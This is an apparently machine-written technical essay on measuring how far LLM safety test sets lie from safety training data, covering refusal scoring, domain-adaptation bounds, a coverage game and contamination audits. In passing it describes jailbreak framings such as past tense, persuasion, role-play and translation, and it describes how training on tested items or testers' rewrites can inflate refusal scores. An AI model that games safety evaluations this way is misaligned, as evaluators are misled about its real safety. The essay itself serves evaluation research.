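# Measuring how far a safety test set lies from the safety training data

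## What the distance is measured between, and why it is measured

A safety test set is a collection of prompts for measuring whether a language model behaves safely, most often whether it declines harmful requests. The safety training data are the prompts and responses from which the model learned to decline. A distance between the two measures how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts. This affects how to interpret a test score, because refusing a near copy of a training prompt is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than refusing a request unlike anything in training. Researchers often describe a test set as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that its prompts come from a different distribution than the training prompts, without reporting a distance.

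### How a model learns to refuse, and how researchers score it

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large general corpus, much of it from the web. Safety training comes afterwards, uses far less data, and usually combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to a fixed set of prompts. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

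In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use "refusal training" to mean plain supervised fine-tuning. They paired 800 illegal instructions with direct refusals such as "I'm sorry", added 2,500 harmless instructions with helpful answers, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. A larger version used 5,000 illegal and 30,000 harmless instructions. Safety training data in this sense therefore include prompts that the model should answer.

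The usual score is the refusal rate, the share of sampled responses that decline the request. Refusals are often identified by a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or harmful and sometimes labels refusals too. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports such scores for Olmo-3-7B-Base, a base model (one that has not yet had safety training), on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. With eight responses sampled per prompt, the model refused 56.3 percent of the time on the unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent on the safe ones, and the guard model WildGuard rated 27.3 percent of responses harmful. Evidently a model can refuse many unsafe prompts before safety training starts.

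A refusal rate is not the same as a safety rate. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a classifier for explicit refusals and the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B disagreed on roughly a tenth of 91,090 responses to harmful prompts. In 92 percent of those disagreements, the classifier found no refusal but the guard model rated the response safe. Guard models also have their own training data, which was undisclosed for four of the nine examined in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). That paper inserts stock refusal phrases into responses and counts how often the verdict flips. Some researchers hedge by pooling verdicts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a majority vote of three guard models to judge harm, though it relies on WildGuard alone to identify refusals. Any claim that failures grow with distance depends partly on which scorer defined a failure.

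### What a pass on the test set shows

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful test prompts, and each of the 100 closely resembles an example in the safety training data. The model may have learned to recognise harmful requests, or it may have learned those particular requests and little beyond them. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers can train directly on the items in fixed public benchmarks, and that one round of testing then cannot distinguish a genuine fix from a patch that memorises the tested input. *GuardVal* (2025) calls good results that come from familiar inputs "false safety". If the 100 prompts instead lie far from everything in the safety training data, memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the refusals.

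The distance also affects how to interpret a model's failures. A model that fails on test prompts close to its training prompts has learned the training prompts badly, while one that fails only on distant prompts has learned something narrow, which more varied training data might or might not broaden.

Contamination audits check whether the training data contains test items or near copies of them, which are cases where the distance is close to zero. A weaker and more common assurance is that the test prompts are "held-out", which means only that they were not used in training. The six held-out sets in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* include the evaluation split of WildJailbreak and a separate dataset, ClearHarm. Both are held-out, but their distances from a given training set could differ greatly.

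Distance matters for harmless test prompts as well. A model could refuse every harmful question on a topic by refusing the whole topic, and a test set with only harmful prompts would not reveal it. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse certain requests for political persuasion and then measured wrongful refusals on new, legitimate prompts near the same boundary. The wrongful refusal rate fell to between 0.03 and 0.08 when the training data paired harmful and legitimate prompts across the boundary, and rose to 0.49 without the pairs. The difficult cases here are legitimate prompts that lie close to refused training prompts.

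### Why "in" or "out" is too coarse

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two datasets as different in distribution when the joint probability p(x, y) of an input x and its right output y is not the same for both. The most common case in the review is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right output for any given input stays the same. Much safety testing fits that description, because a harmful request in an unusual style still calls for a refusal.

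As a yes-or-no test, though, this definition counts almost every test set as out-of-distribution, because two sets of prompts by different writers will rarely have identical distributions. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) takes the point further for images. In data with very many dimensions, even ordinary test items fall outside the convex hull of the training set (roughly, the region enclosed by the training points), so only the training items themselves are unambiguously in-distribution.

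Researchers therefore decide by convention what counts as out-of-distribution (OOD), and their conventions differ. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023) points out that some use the term for a different dataset on the same task, while others apply it to any data absent from training, even a subset of the same dataset. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some researchers count only new classes of object, while others also count changes of style, context or domain. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data when the progress holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four kinds of data that the term covers.

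Refusal research uses "in-distribution" and "OOD" in its own way. When Wang and colleagues tested their refusal-trained models, "in-distribution" meant plain illegal instructions, even though these came from two datasets that had not supplied the training prompts. "OOD" meant four kinds of jailbreak (a prompt built to get round refusal), including requests in the past tense and requests wrapped in persuasion. The models did well on the plain instructions and poorly on the jailbreaks. The labels are reasonable, but "OOD" covers both past-tense and persuasive requests, although putting a question in the past tense may well change it less than building a persuasive case around it.

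Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which no particular grain of sand turns a heap into something else. An image benchmark, for example, may count "African bush elephant" as novel relative to "African elephant". They propose measuring the degree of shift instead, in both content and style, with eight levels for each. Most of the methods they tested for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images scored nearly 40 percent higher at the largest shift in content than at the smallest, while shifts in style made much less difference. A single OOD label would have averaged over these differences. In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, shash42 similarly argues that how well a language model copes depends on how far a query lies from what it saw in training, so generalisation is a spectrum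 and the in/out distinction misdescribes it.

Studies often claim to test generalisation without considering how the test data relate to the training data. Hupkes and colleagues, who classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalisation in language processing, call this an "assumed shift". The share of such experiments had grown in the years before their review. They suspect the main cause is the use of very large training corpora, often closed to outsiders, which make the comparison hard or impossible. Where the data are available, even crude checks help. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022) compares its out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets with the training data on sentence length, frequent words and perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a model finds a text. All the OOD sets had much higher perplexity than the training data. However, the Finnish OOD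 set did not differ widely from the ordinary test set, which the label "OOD" alone would not have shown.

### The four choices behind every distance

Anyone who computes a distance chooses a reference set, a unit, a representation and a summary, whether or not the write-up names them.

The reference set is the text from which the test set's distance is measured. Hupkes and colleagues treat it as a separate axis of their classification, since a test set may differ from the fine-tuning data, the pretraining data or both. A prompt can be unlike anything in the safety training data but very similar to text in the pretraining data, so a distance has no clear meaning unless the reference set is named.

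Distance from the training data can be measured for each test prompt or for the test set as a whole. Measuring it for each prompt lets a researcher check whether the more distant prompts are the ones the model fails on. A set-level distance is a single number for the two sets. *GLUE-X* (2022), a benchmark for language understanding, measures set-level distance in two ways for the same pairs of training and test sets, by the words they share and by a statistic on their embeddings.

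The representation is the form in which texts are compared. The simplest option is to compare the words themselves using n-gram overlap. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the overlap is the share of a prompt's n-grams that also occur in the reference set. Another option is an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts tend to lie close together. Researchers can get embeddings from an external model built for the purpose, or use the tested model's own activations, the internal vectors it computes while processing the prompt. They usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One minus the similarity serves as a distance.

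The summary turns many comparisons into one figure. This may be the distance to the closest reference prompt (the nearest neighbour), the average distance to all reference prompts, or coverage, which is the share of test prompts with a reference prompt within some cut-off distance.

A toy example shows how much the representation and the summary can matter. The reference set holds two prompts, "How do I pick a lock?", which the model learned to refuse, and "Which padlock should I buy?", which it learned to answer. Their invented embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1); real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. There are two test prompts, "How can I open a lock without its key?", with the vector (0.96, 0.28), and "How do I pick a lock for my shed?", with the vector (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their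 matching coordinates. The similarity between the first test prompt and the refused prompt is 0.96 × 1 + 0.28 × 0 = 0.96, so the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If each word counts as a token, each test prompt contains eight 2-grams.

| Test prompt | 2-grams shared with the reference set | Distance to the refused prompt | Distance to the answered prompt | Nearest neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
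| How can I open a lock without its key? | 1 of 8 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| How do I pick a lock for my shed? | 5 of 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The shed question is closer to the reference set by shared wording and by average distance, but the question about the key is closer by nearest neighbour in the embedding space. Coverage is 50 percent with a cut-off of 0.10 and 100 percent with a cut-off of 0.25. All of these figures are correct. Nearest-neighbour distance is the natural choice when memorisation is suspected, because one close match is enough for that. Average distance better indicates whether a prompt is typical of the whole set. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang and colleagues build their theory on coverage. They draw a ball around each training prompt, with a fixed radius that represents how far fine-tuning generalises, and call the share of test prompts outside every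 ball the miss ratio.

Real test sets contain the same conflict between wording and meaning. *PatchBench* (2026) starts from a harmful prompt that a model failed to refuse and generates 29 neighbours. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but paraphrase the prompt, translate it, or change its punctuation, letter case or spelling. Another five keep the structure of the request but make the intent harmless. A harmless structural neighbour may share most of the original prompt's n-grams, while a harmful translation may share none.

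Distance can be measured in meaning or in wording, and for refusal it is not clear which is better. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) treats semantic similarity between sentences as more meaningful than a count of token edits. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates a prompt's intent from its surface wording, and proposes that templated refusals in safety data become tied to the wording. A model trained on such data may then refuse harmless prompts that contain the same cues. If so, distance in wording could predict the model's behavior better than distance in meaning, even where it reflects the user's intent less well.

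Researchers need to know both whether a distance tracks the difference they care about and whether models fail more often as it grows. For example, an embedding might perfectly separate French prompts from English ones even though the model refuses equally well in both languages. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) makes a related distinction for machine learning in general, between testing a model on labelled data and predicting its performance without labels, for instance from the discrepancy between training and test data.

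## Theory: what a distance can and cannot say about failure

Two theories link distance to failure. The older one comes from the study of domain adaptation, in which a model trained on one kind of data has to work on another. It sets an upper limit on the error rate on the new data. The newer one assumes that training on a prompt protects every prompt within some radius of it. The two theories require different distance measures, which can rank the same test sets in opposite orders.

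### The domain-adaptation bound

*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006) proves a version of the bound that assumes the same rule determines the right output for both kinds of data. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general version, in which the rule may differ between them.

Both papers treat a model as a classifier h that makes a yes-or-no decision about each input. For refusal, the decision is whether to refuse. Let S be the distribution behind the safety training prompts and T the distribution behind the test prompts. The errors ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the probabilities that h decides wrongly on a prompt drawn from S or from T, so a wrongful refusal counts just as much as a harmful answer. The 2010 bound is

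ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

plus a correction for sampling when the divergence d_HΔH comes from a finite number of prompts.

The source error ε_S(h) is the error on new prompts from the training distribution, and it can be estimated on a held-out split of the safety data. It differs from the error on the training prompts themselves, which a model could reduce to zero by memorising them.

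The divergence depends on H, the class of classifiers considered. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the training prompts and some fraction of the test prompts. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs in H, is ½ d_HΔH, which lies between 0 and 1. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right responses, and researchers usually approximate it by training a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart.

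The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if one refusal rule works well on both sets.

To prove the bound, we define the ideal classifier as the one with combined error λ. The model's test error is at most the ideal classifier's test error plus the rate at which the two disagree on test prompts. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on training prompts by at most ½ d_HΔH. On training prompts they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

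### Why a ceiling is not a forecast

Suppose that a model has a source error of 2 percent, that the divergence term is 30 percent, and that λ is at most 5 percent. Its test error is then at most 2 + 30 + 5 = 37 percent, but it could still have no failures on the test set. (If λ were exactly 5 percent, the test error would be at least 3 percent, because the source and test errors of any classifier in H, including the tested one, must add up to at least λ.) The 30 percent comes from the pair of classifiers in H whose rate of disagreement differs most between the source data and the test set, and that pair may have nothing to do with how the tested model behaves. A second test set with an upper bound of 60 percent could therefore produce fewer failures than the first.

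An experiment in the 2006 paper by Ben-David and colleagues shows that the error can rise when the distance falls. They trained a program to label words by part of speech on financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original 3 million features, the estimated distance was 1.796 out of a maximum of 2, and the error was 25.3 percent. Projecting the features at random onto 200 dimensions cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1 percent, because the projection discarded information needed for the task. A projection learned from unlabelled text in both fields had about the same distance, 0.211, but an error of only 21.6 percent. The texts were the same each time, so a small distance can simply mean that the representation is poor.

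Distance did track error in the 2010 paper. Classifiers learned to tell positive from negative reviews of one type of product, and the more distant those reviews were from clothing reviews, the worse the classifiers did on clothing. This case was favourable because words of praise are much the same for books and for kitchenware, so one good rule probably exists for all the products, and the experimenters treated λ as negligible. Even here, they warned that their plotted bounds were "not meant to be numerical proxies for the true error".

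The sampling correction equals 4√((2V log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m), where m is the number of prompts sampled from each side, δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class H is. The review classifiers had a V of 1,601, and each product had between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the correction is about 9.7, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can never exceed 1. A class as flexible as a large language model would need far more data.

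### The divergence depends on the class of models

The distance between the same two sets of prompts depends on what H contains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives the two extremes for a closely related divergence. If H contains only classifiers that give every input the same answer, the divergence between any two distributions is zero. If H contains every possible classifier, the divergence becomes the total variation distance, which is greater than zero whenever the two distributions differ.

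For refusal, suppose that the training prompts are plain harmful requests and the test prompts are the same requests inside a role-play. If the classifiers in H can respond only to the topic of the request, the divergence is close to zero. If H also contains one classifier that refuses everything and another that refuses everything except role-plays, those two agree on every training prompt and disagree on every test prompt. The divergence term is then 100 percent and the bound is useless, even though the tested model might refuse every role-play.

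This is normal for rich representations. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that the more dimensions the features have, the less likely the two sets are to overlap. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) call such bounds "typically vacuous in practice". Using a simpler H, such as linear classifiers on embeddings, makes the divergence smaller and easier to estimate. But the theorem covers only classifiers in H, and a language model is not a linear classifier on another model's embeddings. The divergence therefore no longer guarantees anything about the language model, though it may still be a useful measure of distance.

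Rosenfeld and Garg's own bound compares the tested model with a single "critic" rather than searching over all pairs of classifiers. They train the critic to agree with the model on the training distribution and disagree with it on the test distribution. The gap between its disagreement rates on the two distributions replaces the divergence. The bound assumes that the true labelling rule would not produce a larger gap than the critic does. No method can bound error on new data without some assumption of this kind.

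Their experiments also show that a guaranteed bound can be less accurate than a direct prediction of the error. On eleven image datasets, excluding models trained to make the two distributions look alike, the true error was at or below the tighter version of their bound in about 99 percent of cases, but that version was off by 15 percentage points on average. Four methods that try to predict the error directly were off by only 7 to 11 points, but the true error was at or below their predictions in just 12 to 30 percent of cases. These methods underestimated the error more as it grew, and in safety testing an underestimate is worse than an overestimate. All of this evidence is from image classifiers, though, and it is unclear how well the critic assumption would hold for refusals.

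### When the inputs look alike but the right response changes

A distance computed from prompts alone does not reflect changes in the right response. Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which such a change makes a classifier fail completely. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A classifier that assigns 1 between −½ and 1½ and 0 elsewhere is right on both sets. Suppose each training input x is now represented by x + 1 and each test input by x − 1. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so every measure of distance between the two distributions gives zero. But each point now needs opposite labels in training and in testing. The errors of any classifier that uses this representation sum to 100 percent across the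 two sets, so one that is perfect on the training set is wrong on the entire test set. The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1, but someone who looked only at the distance would not detect the problem.

Embedding a prompt can have the same effect. Suppose a model learned to refuse questions about lethal drug doses from anonymous users, and the test set contains the same questions from a hospital's poison unit, which the model should answer. If the embedding covers only the question and not the context, the distance between the training and test questions is zero even though they require opposite responses.

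A difference in the share of harmful prompts also causes problems, even if the right response to each prompt stays the same. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves that if the training and test sets are perfectly aligned in a representation but have different shares of each label, a classifier that makes no errors on the training set must make some on the test set. For example, the refusal training mixture described earlier has 800 illegal and 2,500 harmless instructions, so a model that handles it perfectly refuses 24 percent of it. If a test set of disguised harmful requests has exactly the same distribution in the model's representation, the model also refuses 24 percent of those requests and fails on the other 76 percent. It therefore makes sense to measure the distance from harmful test prompts to the refused and the answered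 training prompts separately.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds throughout this literature contain a source error, a divergence and a term like λ, which it calls "nonestimable". Estimating λ requires test prompts with known right responses. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough such data would not need to adapt a classifier from other data. In safety testing, an evaluator who knows the right responses can run the model and count its failures. The bound would be most useful for prompts that nobody has tested, but λ has to be assumed for those prompts. When Wang and colleagues apply an informal version of the bound to their refusal-trained models, they treat λ as an irreducible term and concentrate on the divergence.

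### Protection within a radius

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang and colleagues start from single prompts instead of distributions. Each prompt is a point in an embedding space, and ε is the radius of the protected ball around each training prompt. If 30 of 100 test queries are outside every ball, the miss ratio is 0.3.

The analysis then allows both sides to move. In each round, an evaluator sends queries, and the miss ratio depends on the balls already in place. The trainer sees the queries, adds them to the training data, and may also add altered copies. Both sides make new prompts only by transforming old ones, for instance by paraphrasing them. The evaluator wins by keeping the miss ratio high for a set number of rounds.

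The simplest version uses a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator starts at 0 and moves 1/p of the way round each time, while the trainer can shift copies of prompts by multiples of 1/q. With p = 5 and q = 3, the evaluator's queries are at 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 fifteenths, and the trainer's shifts are 5 or 10 fifteenths. A shifted copy of one query can get no closer than one fifteenth to another query. For example, shifting the query at 0 by 5 fifteenths puts the copy one fifteenth away from the query at 6 fifteenths. The critical radius is therefore 1/15 (in general, the greatest common divisor of p and q, divided by pq).

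If ε is below 1/15, shifted copies protect none of the evaluator's other queries, and the trainer has to memorise the queries one at a time. The miss ratios are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and then 0, when the evaluator comes back to the start. If ε is 0.08, or 1.2 fifteenths, the trainer can do better:

| Round | Query (in fifteenths) | Miss ratio | What the trainer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3, and copies of 0 and 3 shifted by 10, at 10 and 13 |
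| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 | nothing needed |

The copy at 10 protects the query at 9, and the copy at 13 protects the one at 12, so all five queries are safe after three misses. The trainer can stop a query sooner by shifting 0 by 5 straight after round 0. This protects the query at 6, and the first zero then comes in round 2. If ε exceeds 2/15, the first zero can come in round 1.

A small change in the radius thus separates memorisation from generalisation. The trainer's choice of transformations matters just as much. If q is 5 instead of 3, the trainer's shifts land exactly on the evaluator's queries, and the first zero can come in round 1 however small ε is. If q is 4, a small ε again gives five misses. By analogy, a developer who augments the safety data with the same rewrites the testers use can get a good score with almost no generalisation.

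### What the circle leaves out

Real prompt spaces differ from the circle in ways that mostly make the trainer's job harder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only one dimension. Seven balls of radius 0.08 cover the whole circle, but covering a space with ten such dimensions takes at least 90 million balls of the same radius, if distance is the largest difference along any one dimension. Real prompts presumably occupy a small part of their embedding space, but the analysis of the circle does not show how small.

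Transformations of real prompts are not rigid shifts either. The same paper fitted simple formulas to how 13 rewrites move prompts in models' embedding spaces. A scaling plus a shift explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation, and a shift alone did clearly worse. Applying rot13, a letter-substitution cipher, twice restores the original text, but applying the fitted operation twice reproduced the original in only about half of the relevant dimensions.

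The model also gives every ball the same radius and a sharp edge. Refusal could well fade gradually and extend further in some directions than in others; the curves the paper fits to its own fine-tuning experiment allow for a gradual change. The theory also assumes no protection before training, whereas even a base model refuses many harmful prompts. A query outside every ball is therefore not necessarily a failure, so the miss ratio is not a failure rate.

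The game's most serious omission is probably harmless prompts. A larger ε is always better for the trainer in the game, but a ball around a request to write a phishing email could also contain a request for a sample phishing email for staff training, which the model should not refuse. The domain-adaptation bound at least counts such a refusal as an error.

### A divergence or a radius

An extreme test set shows how differently the theories define distance. Suppose the safety training data consist of 1,000 different prompts and the test set is one of these repeated 100 times. In the coverage model, the miss ratio is 0 for any radius. The divergence, however, is close to its maximum if H contains two classifiers that disagree only on this prompt, because they disagree on 100 percent of the test set and 0.1 percent of the training set. The coverage model's result is more sensible here, since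 the trained model has seen the prompt.

Suppose the test prompts are fresh draws from the same distribution as the training prompts, but each is slightly more than ε from its nearest training prompt. Then the divergence is 0 and the miss ratio is 1. A divergence of 0 means only that the trained model will fail as often as it does on other fresh prompts from that distribution, and that rate could be low or high. The bound takes the rate as given, while the coverage model is meant to explain it. If the trained model refuses 98 percent of fresh harmful prompts, the assumed ε was too small.

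The theories also need different data. A random sample of the safety training prompts is enough to estimate a divergence, with some sampling error. A radius requires nearly the full set, because a missing prompt may be the near neighbour that puts a test query inside a ball. It also requires an embedding in which equal distances mean roughly equal protection, whatever the topic or kind of rewrite. A set-level divergence does not require such an embedding, but it cannot identify the prompts most likely to fail.

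The radius has one practical advantage over λ, which is that an experimenter who controls the safety training data can measure it by fine-tuning a model on known prompts and testing how far from those prompts it still refuses.

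## Overlap audits: matching single prompts by wording and by meaning

Applying a radius of protection requires finding the nearest training prompt to each test prompt. Developers already run a similar search in contamination audits, usually to delete copies of test items before training. The same search can measure each safety test prompt's distance from the training data. It can compare either the wording of two prompts or their embeddings, and each comparison leads to a different kind of error about refusal.

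### Scoring one prompt

A test prompt t with L tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams. Its n-gram overlap with a reference set R is

O_n(t, R) = (number of n-grams in t that also occur in R) / (L − n + 1)

The embedding score is the highest cosine similarity between t and any prompt r in R:

s(t, R) = max over r in R of e(t)·e(r) / (‖e(t)‖ ‖e(r)‖)

Here e(t) is the embedding of t, the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and ‖e(t)‖ is the length of that vector. Subtracting either score from 1 gives a prompt-level distance.

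Suppose R holds a single prompt that the model learned to refuse, "how do I pick a lock on a front door". The harmless question "how do I pick a colour for a front door" has eight 3-grams and shares four of them with the refused prompt: "how do I", "do I pick", "I pick a" and "a front door". By this measure, it is fairly close to the training data. The harmful question "what is the way to open a house door without its key" has ten 3-grams and shares none, so it is as far from the training data as possible, although it asks for the same thing as the refused prompt.

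The overlap also depends heavily on n:

| n | Overlap of the colour question | Overlap of the key question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| 2 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 11 |
| 3 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| 13 | no 13-grams | no 13-grams |

A longer n-gram removes the false match with the colour question, but no choice of n will detect that the key question repeats the refused request. Long n-grams also fail on short prompts. A 13-gram rule cannot flag a ten-word prompt, even an exact copy, unless the auditor adds a separate check for short prompts.

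Even with n fixed, the result depends on what the auditor counts. The four shared 3-grams are half of the colour question's 3-grams, but they cover eight of its ten words. A rule that flags prompts with more than 50 percent overlap therefore flags this question only if the auditor counts covered words instead of 3-grams.

The direction of the comparison matters most for jailbreaks. Suppose someone copies the lock question, a training prompt, word for word into a new role-play of 300 words. The resulting test prompt has 308 3-grams, and eight of them, or about 3 percent, come from the training prompt. But all of the training prompt's 3-grams occur in the test prompt, so the overlap in that direction is 100 percent. Contamination audits typically look for a short test item inside a long training document. With jailbreaks, a short training prompt may be inside a long test prompt, so a safety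 audit needs to measure overlap in both directions.

A test prompt can also have a high overlap with R just because R is large. Among many thousands of prompts, a phrase like "how do I" almost certainly occurs somewhere, so the test prompt can match fragments of unrelated training prompts. Comparing the test prompt with one training prompt at a time and keeping the highest score avoids this.

### The rules developers use

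In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published an open recipe for training Llama models after pretraining, including a rule for finding contaminated data. A token in a test item matches a training item if it belongs to an 8-gram that occurs in both. The test item matches if more than 50 percent of its tokens match the same training item, and a training dataset is contaminated if it matches more than 2 percent of any test set. Under this rule, a dataset could contain ten prompts from a 500-prompt safety test and still pass. They chose n-grams over embeddings because they found it hard to use embeddings to tell paraphrases from texts that merely came from a similar distribution. For every skill except safety, they also had a test whose scores they did not look at during development.

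Other developers act on a single match. *MiST* (2026), which trains models for cybersecurity, discards a training sample if it shares one 13-gram with a test item. *Tmax* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, applies the same criterion to task descriptions and notes that larger n gives fewer spurious matches. A large n suits long task descriptions, but many harmful test prompts are a single short sentence, which may be too short to contain a 13-gram.

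*K2-Horizon* (2026) uses 8-grams for questions instead of its default 5-grams. It gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires short items to match more closely than long ones. Weighting by rarity would help in the door example, where "pick a lock" is much more informative about the request than "how do I". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) repeats its scan under several published rules, which is an easy way to check whether a conclusion depends on one of them.

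NVIDIA's pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) first reduces each training sample to the problem it poses and strips out text templates that recur across the dataset. It then compares the sample with every test question, both by n-grams and by the embeddings of parts of the two texts, and shortlists the most likely matches. A language model classifies each shortlisted pair as a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method, similar only in style, or unrelated. The pipeline removes a sample if the model finds severe contamination.

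Across 30 benchmarks, this process removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09 percent of the data used after pretraining. The removed samples matched 6 percent of the test questions. The judge found severe contamination in only about 3 percent of the pairs it examined, so deleting everything on the shortlist would have removed a lot of harmless data.

NVIDIA also tested the pipeline on its own deliberately contaminated data. It made over 10,000 variants of questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The changes ranged from character noise and cropping to paraphrase, translation and abstraction. The judge identified 87.5 percent of the Terminal-Bench variants and 79.1 percent of the GPQA variants, and it wrongly flagged one of a similar number of unrelated questions from the same fields. Some of the misses may not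 be errors, since a sufficiently abstract version of a question is arguably a different question.

A safety audit could use the same design but ask the judge whether two prompts make the same request and whether they call for the same response. Checking for leaked answers is less useful when the right answer is a refusal. It would also make sense to compare only the prompts, because safety data often repeats stock refusals, which would make unrelated training examples look alike.

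### Overlap in safety data

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) audited the training data of a small guard model for Russian and English. The results apply only to how well the model recognises harmful prompts, because a guard model does not write refusals.

While assembling the data, they compared candidate training rows with four of their own test sets. An early rule matched runs of four characters and removed 92 to 96 percent of the candidates, because almost any two texts in the same language share many such runs. They switched to runs of three words, but a strict limit on near matches still removed too many harmless Russian prompts that they had deliberately paired with harmful ones on the same topic. In the stage that supplied most of the final data, they therefore deleted only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long and flagged near matches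 for review.

The problem with the paired prompts is likely to recur in safety work. A strict overlap filter could delete the kind of pairs that limited wrongful refusals in the political persuasion experiment if the test set covers the same boundary as those pairs.

After training, Oblakov and colleagues scanned all 736,803 texts in the training corpus for matches with most of their test sets. They checked the scan by putting test items back into the corpus and confirming that it found them. In Aegis-2.0, an English safety test set, 21.3 percent of the 1,964 prompts overlapped with the training data, and 176 were verbatim copies with real content. The researchers had filtered against Aegis-2.0 and three other sets, so overlap can remain even when developers say they have decontaminated their data. The overlap was 27.1 percent for a Russian set of prompt injections (inputs that try to override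 a model's instructions), which they had not filtered against.

They then removed overlapping prompts and scored the guard again. On Aegis-2.0 they used the F1 score, which combines missed harmful prompts and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. Removing the exact matches left it at 0.823. Removing every prompt with at least 50 percent overlap lowered it only to 0.809, so near copies do not seem to have inflated the score by much. The test is weak, though, because the remaining prompts may include paraphrases of training prompts, and the removed prompts may have been easier or harder than the rest for other reasons. On the Russian injections, the guard missed only 4 of 4,417 prompts, so removing items could hardly change the score. Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating that result as an independent estimate of generalisation.

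Overlap can vary greatly between test sets even when the reference set is the same. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied whether safety text at the end of pretraining makes refusal more durable, and checked three sets of harmful prompts against the sources of that text:

| Test set | Overlapping prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2 of 520 | 0.4 percent |
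| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 | 1.5 percent |
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 | 19.6 percent |

BeaverTails was one of the sources of the safety text, and 185 of its 196 matches were exact. Lu and colleagues excluded the overlapping prompts from their main results. An average over the three full sets would have mixed many prompts from the model's training data with others that were probably not in it.

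These figures apply only to the safety text from pretraining. The models learned to refuse from separate supervised fine-tuning data, and AdvBench could be much closer to that data. The appendix that reports the figures also gives no matching rule, so the count of 2 AdvBench prompts could mean that AdvBench is far from the safety text, or only that it is worded differently.

### Translation, encoding and framing

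Oblakov and colleagues' results show that a word-based scan can almost completely miss a translation. Their English set of prompt injections is a translation of the same underlying items as their Russian set. The scan found 27.1 percent overlap with the training data for the Russian set and 0.07 percent for the English one. They note that the low English figure does not show that the items are independent of the training data, because the scan only matches words within one language.

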